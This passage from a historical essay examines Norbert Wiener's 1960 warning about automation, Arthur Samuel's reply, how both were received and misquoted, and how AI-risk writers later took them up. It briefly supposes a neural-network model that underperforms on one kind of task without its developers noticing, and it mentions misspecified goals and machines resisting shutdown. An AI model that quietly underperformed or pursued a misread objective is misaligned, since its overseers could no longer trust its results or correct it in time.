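Samuel's 1981 comments are harsher. He wrote them for Wiener's collected works, in response to the paper on automatic machinery, which Samuel dated to 1952. He found that paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He said Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in later years. He called it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

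Yet Samuel also thought the calmer paper had been too complacent about what computers could do. He said Wiener's confidence in 1952 rested partly on a belief that computers would always be severely limited, because they were so much bulkier than a brain with the same number of parts. By 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. Computers were now used mainly to store and process information, which Wiener had thought they could not do. The automatic factory he had expected was still not fully a reality.

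These corrections are hard to reconcile with the verdict. If Wiener felt safe partly because he thought machines would stay weak, and they did not, then he had lost that reason. Samuel needed a different one, and he cited the good record of computers so far. That record was evidence against anyone who had predicted a disaster by 1981, but it was much weaker evidence about machines that nobody can stop in time, since most computers until then had been easy to switch off.

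The 1981 text mentions the article only as an example of Wiener's later papers. Samuel also wrote a separate comment on the article, which appears at page 742 of the collected works. The remark about paranoia comes from his comments on the earlier paper, not the separate one on the article.

### Neural networks

Near the end of the refutation, Samuel made an exception for neural networks, which matters for present systems. People would train these networks with rewards and punishments instead of programming them step by step, and he accepted that their behaviour might be unpredictable and therefore dangerous. He thought the networks of 1960 were too small to worry about, but that practical ones would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had been able to give. In his 1962 paper, he likewise treated the study of "random nets" as a fundamentally different approach from work on search and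 planning.

Today's leading models are very large neural networks. Their developers write the training procedure but not the rules that determine the trained model's words and actions. Samuel's third claim, that a machine's intentions follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified, is therefore much harder to apply to these models.

Suppose such a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades. Nobody had a proof to put into the model, so the proof would be original in any ordinary sense. Samuel could still say that it followed from the training and the axioms. But mathematicians also work from their education and the axioms, so by that standard they would not be original either.

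We would learn nothing from the proof about whether the model has a will, because a model can solve a problem without caring about the answer. We would also learn little about unforeseen harm, because proving a stated conjecture is an unusually safe task. The goal is exact, and people can check the result even if they don't understand how the model found it.

Suppose instead that a model does worse on one kind of task than on another that is no harder, and that its developers didn't intend this and don't notice it for some time.

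The gap in the model's results couldn't establish that it disliked the work and had a will of its own, because training could have produced the gap without giving the model anything Samuel would have called a will. The case would not be much of a test of originality either, since people have long done bad work quietly.

But the system could do harm the developers had not foreseen, and they would have no reason to use the off switch. Samuel's advice to set the purpose carefully might not have prevented this. They might have rewarded the wrong thing during training, or rewarded the right thing and got a model that had learned something else.

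## How were the article and the reply received and quoted?

*Science* had about 62,000 subscribers when it printed Wiener's article. In a survey of roughly a tenth of them, reported that June, just over half said they passed their copies on, and the editor estimated the total readership at 130,000 or more. Of the respondents, 78 per cent said they usually read the articles. They were probably keener readers than those who didn't respond, but even half that share of the total readership would be about 50,000 people. Samuel's refutation went out to much the same audience in September.

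### Newspapers and letters in 1960

Newspapers covered both sides. Freethink dates only one of its clippings, a page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". It probably followed Samuel's refutation, since he was IBM's best-known voice on the subject, though the plural "experts" could refer to a wider company statement. A group of three undated clippings includes headlines about automation and national defence. Those would fit the article's passage on war games, but Wiener may also have discussed war games in Chicago, so they could follow either the lecture or the article.

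Reporters also called Wiener a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. They may well have got the comparison from Wiener, who mentions Butler. Judging by that comparison and the IBM headline, the press seems to have treated the dispute as one about machines taking over, which was the part of Wiener's case that Arthur Samuel answered best. People today quote almost nothing but Wiener's warning about purposes, which is much harder to put in a headline.

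Neither piece caused an obvious dispute among the journal's readers. Four weeks after the article, the letters in *Science* were about the origin of life, a graph of background radiation and the naming of species. Four weeks after the reply, they were about small high schools, ancient tobacco and the committee's July report on science and human welfare. Letters about Wiener or Samuel may have appeared in other weeks.

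The letter about the committee gives some idea of what its supporters thought urgent. Benjamin de Leon of Newark wanted the AAAS to defend the chemist Linus Pauling. A senator was threatening Pauling with a contempt citation unless he named the people who had helped him gather petitions against atom-bomb tests. The possibility that a learning machine might one day misjudge a war was a more remote concern.

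### Other views of intelligent machines

Other writers besides Wiener and Samuel argued about machine intelligence in *Science* that year. Paul Armer of the research institute RAND, in his paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", listed pieces there by MacGowan and by Mortimer Taube, a specialist in information retrieval who soon published a book against the idea of thinking machines. Armer rejected the claim, also made by Samuel, that a machine can only do what it is told, but he did not share Wiener's fears. He wanted research on intelligent machines to go ahead, so he had no interest in frightening anybody.

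In 1960 Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked for the American space programme, coined the word "cyborg" for a hybrid of organism and artefact. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, they thought such a hybrid could leave people free to explore, create, think and feel in a highly mechanised place like a spaceship. Wiener's article treats people and machines as separate agents that may misunderstand each other, whereas Clynes and Kline hoped to remove much of that separation.

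### How Wiener changed his own warning

Wiener kept using the material until he died in March 1964. The second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961) discusses the checkers program again. Its preface also helps explain the puzzling "13 years" at the start of the article, since it gives the same figure but counts from when Wiener wrote the book.

*God and Golem, Inc.* came out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. Wiener says in the preface that the book was "completely rewritten and reorganized". The note in *Science* gives much less detail about the Chicago lecture. In the book, Wiener added the demand that a machine's makers foresee every step. It won a posthumous National Book Award in a new category for science, philosophy and religion (The Marginalian, 2019).

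Wiener gave the shortest version of his warning in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, which U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, less than four weeks before his death. Asked whether military decisions now required computers, he said yes, but warned that anyone using a formal test of victory had "better be sure that your criterion is what you really want". Otherwise, he said, the computer might win the war technically and destroy everything.

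The article described the danger as a "colorful imitation" of our purpose, while the interview described it as "a formalization of what you want". The newer phrase is less memorable but explains more, because an imitation could be a crude fake that a careful person would spot, whereas even a careful person can leave something out when writing down a goal for a machine.

Wiener also didn't mention speed in his warning in the interview. He may have thought it unnecessary, because hardly anything could be faster or more irrevocable than a nuclear war. Still, people who now quote the 1960 sentence without its clause about speed are leaving out what Wiener himself left out in the interview.

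He changed several other points as well:

| Subject | The article, 1960 | The interview, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Machines beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play | The machine beat its inventor "after a while", until he learned more about the game |
| Chess | Learning machines play a fair amateur game | Machines will get there, but it is "a much bigger job" |
| Automatic factories | The bottle factory ruins its owner | A factory can make more than the whole market can consume, so automation no longer suits laissez-faire competition |
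| Jobs | Not discussed | Computers will take many more jobs, and people will need to be valued for something else |

The answers on checkers and chess were improvements. The factory example has a new lesson in the interview. In the article, the owner learned too late that he should have stopped production, but in the interview the problem is the whole system of competition, which one well-informed owner could do little about.

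Wiener's statements about machines taking over changed the most. The article describes Butler's catastrophe as coming "nearer and nearer". By 1964 Wiener was calling the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, it would be suicide, not assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". Machines could declare war, he said, only if people created a setup by which they would.

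Samuel could have accepted nearly all of this. Wiener had already blamed human stupidity, rather than any will in the machine, in the paper on automatic machinery that Samuel later praised. He may therefore have been returning to an older and better way of putting it, rather than responding to Samuel's refutation.

Wiener also proposed a remedy. He said the military needed systems that predict what would happen if people pushed the button under many different circumstances, and that indicate when not to push it, rather than systems that indicate when to push it. People would then keep the decision. But the forecasts would need a basis, and Wiener had just said that there are no experts in atomic war and that artificial criteria of success are highly dangerous. A forecasting system built on the same war games could mislead its users in the same way, although they could still reject its forecasts.

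He did not think anyone could go back to a world without computers, and he compared knowledge of them to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told the magazine much the same, saying that you can't stop a river from reaching the sea, but you can build dams. Wiener pointed out that people do not have to use a new weapon as soon as they have made it.

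In the interview, Wiener said he had a hunch that within a decade or so computers would be using substances related to genes for their memory, but this did not happen.

### The collected works

Judging by the contents list of the volume of Wiener's collected works on cybernetics and society, the article is the only paper there with three separate commentaries. The philosopher Richard Rudner discussed it together with nine other papers, including the 1964 interview, in about twelve pages titled "Morality and cybernetics". Samuel then had a page on the article alone, and Pesi Masani, the mathematician who edited the volume, followed him with up to five. The article itself takes up four pages.

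Rudner was a natural choice because he was known for arguing that scientists can't avoid value judgements. They have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Wiener's machine owners face a similar problem when they decide how sure they must be of a purpose before they start.

Samuel was a more surprising choice, because he had sharply attacked Wiener in 1960. His three commentaries in the volume cover seven papers. The order of the last few commentaries suggests that Masani wanted the final word on the article, and he gave himself far more space than he gave Samuel.

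### Rediscovery

Two of Wiener's texts on machines drew new attention in 2013. The *New York Times* printed excerpts from one of them, an unpublished 1949 essay, and other outlets then covered it. Vice summarized the essay as predicting that the outcome would depend on how stupidly people behaved as machines became more intelligent.

The same year, readers worried about risks from AI noticed similarities between the 1960 article and their own debates. They compared the passages on war games and the sorcerer's apprentice to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. In Yudkowsky's story, which resembles "The Monkey's Paw", someone asks a wishing device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building and throws her body clear. The readers also connected the article to an argument about whether people would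 build AI only as a tool that advises them, or as an agent that acts on its own.

The overlap does not show that Wiener influenced these writers. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* says his concerns have "no doubt" influenced those of his successors, but it gives no evidence of a link. Stories about badly worded wishes are very old, and anyone who thinks about machines that follow instructions literally is likely to think of one. If people in this field still saw the resemblance as a discovery in 2013, many of them had probably worked out the idea without him. Wiener could still have influenced them indirectly, through teachers or through books that borrowed from him.

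Stuart Russell has probably done more than anyone else to spread Wiener's sentence about purposes. He uses it to introduce the problem of machines that effectively pursue a badly specified objective. But his own proposal, for machines that stay uncertain about what people want, goes against Wiener's advice. Wiener told owners to be "quite sure" of the purpose before they started the machine, and Russell doubts that anybody can be.

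Pessimists Archive uses the article for nearly the opposite purpose. In a piece written 74 years after the 1949 essay, it places Wiener in a line of false prophets from Butler to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Yudkowsky. It says that neither Butler's prophecies nor Wiener's came true, and adds ironically that this time, "like last time", things are different. One reader commented that such a long history of concern suggests, if anything, that the concern is well founded.

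Neither inference deserves much weight, because people can worry about something for a century and be wrong, or be right about it far too early. Failed predictions do count against Wiener's forecast that learning machines would soon help to run wars, but not against his warning about purposes, which gave no date.

### Variants of the "purpose" sentence

Wiener's sentence about machines we cannot interfere with is often shortened and reworded. The common version changes "cannot efficiently interfere" to "cannot interfere effectively" and has an ellipsis in place of his clause about fast and irrevocable action, just before "we had better be quite sure". Many quotations also stop at "really desire", leaving out the mention of a colourful imitation.

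Misquoting Wiener's "efficiently" as "effectively" does little harm. To a modern reader, "efficiently" may suggest that the owner could step in with extra effort. Wiener's reason that the owner can't do so was that he has no data to act on until the machine has finished, so "effectively" may even be closer to what Wiener meant. The misquotation is also useful for tracing who has copied from whom.

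The ellipsis matters much more. It removes Wiener's explanation that people lose control because the machine acts before they know what is going on, and with it his point about knowing when to press the switch. Without that clause, the sentence covers any machine that people can't control, including one that resists being switched off. Many writers on AI now worry about this last case, so the shortened quotation makes Wiener sound as if he had their problem in mind.

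Some quotations cut even the opening "if" clause and keep only the advice to be sure of the purpose, which turns a warning about a special kind of machine into a rule for every machine. Omitting the phrase "colourful imitation" distorts the passage less, but it obscures Wiener's worry that people would mistakenly choose a goal that only looks right.

Dating the printed sentence to 1959 assumes that Wiener had already used those words in his Chicago lecture. Pessimists Archive moved the "nominal victory on points" passage back to 1949, which is more misleading because Wiener had no learning machine to point to then. The earlier date makes his warning seem more prophetic than it was and based on less evidence than he had.

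Quotations tend to represent Samuel's views less well than Wiener's. Pessimists Archive, to its credit, mentions Samuel's reply, but it quotes only the best-known lines and omits his remarks on the thermostat and his exception for neural networks. Its readers would not learn that Samuel, who worked at IBM, accepted the sentence for which people now remember Wiener.
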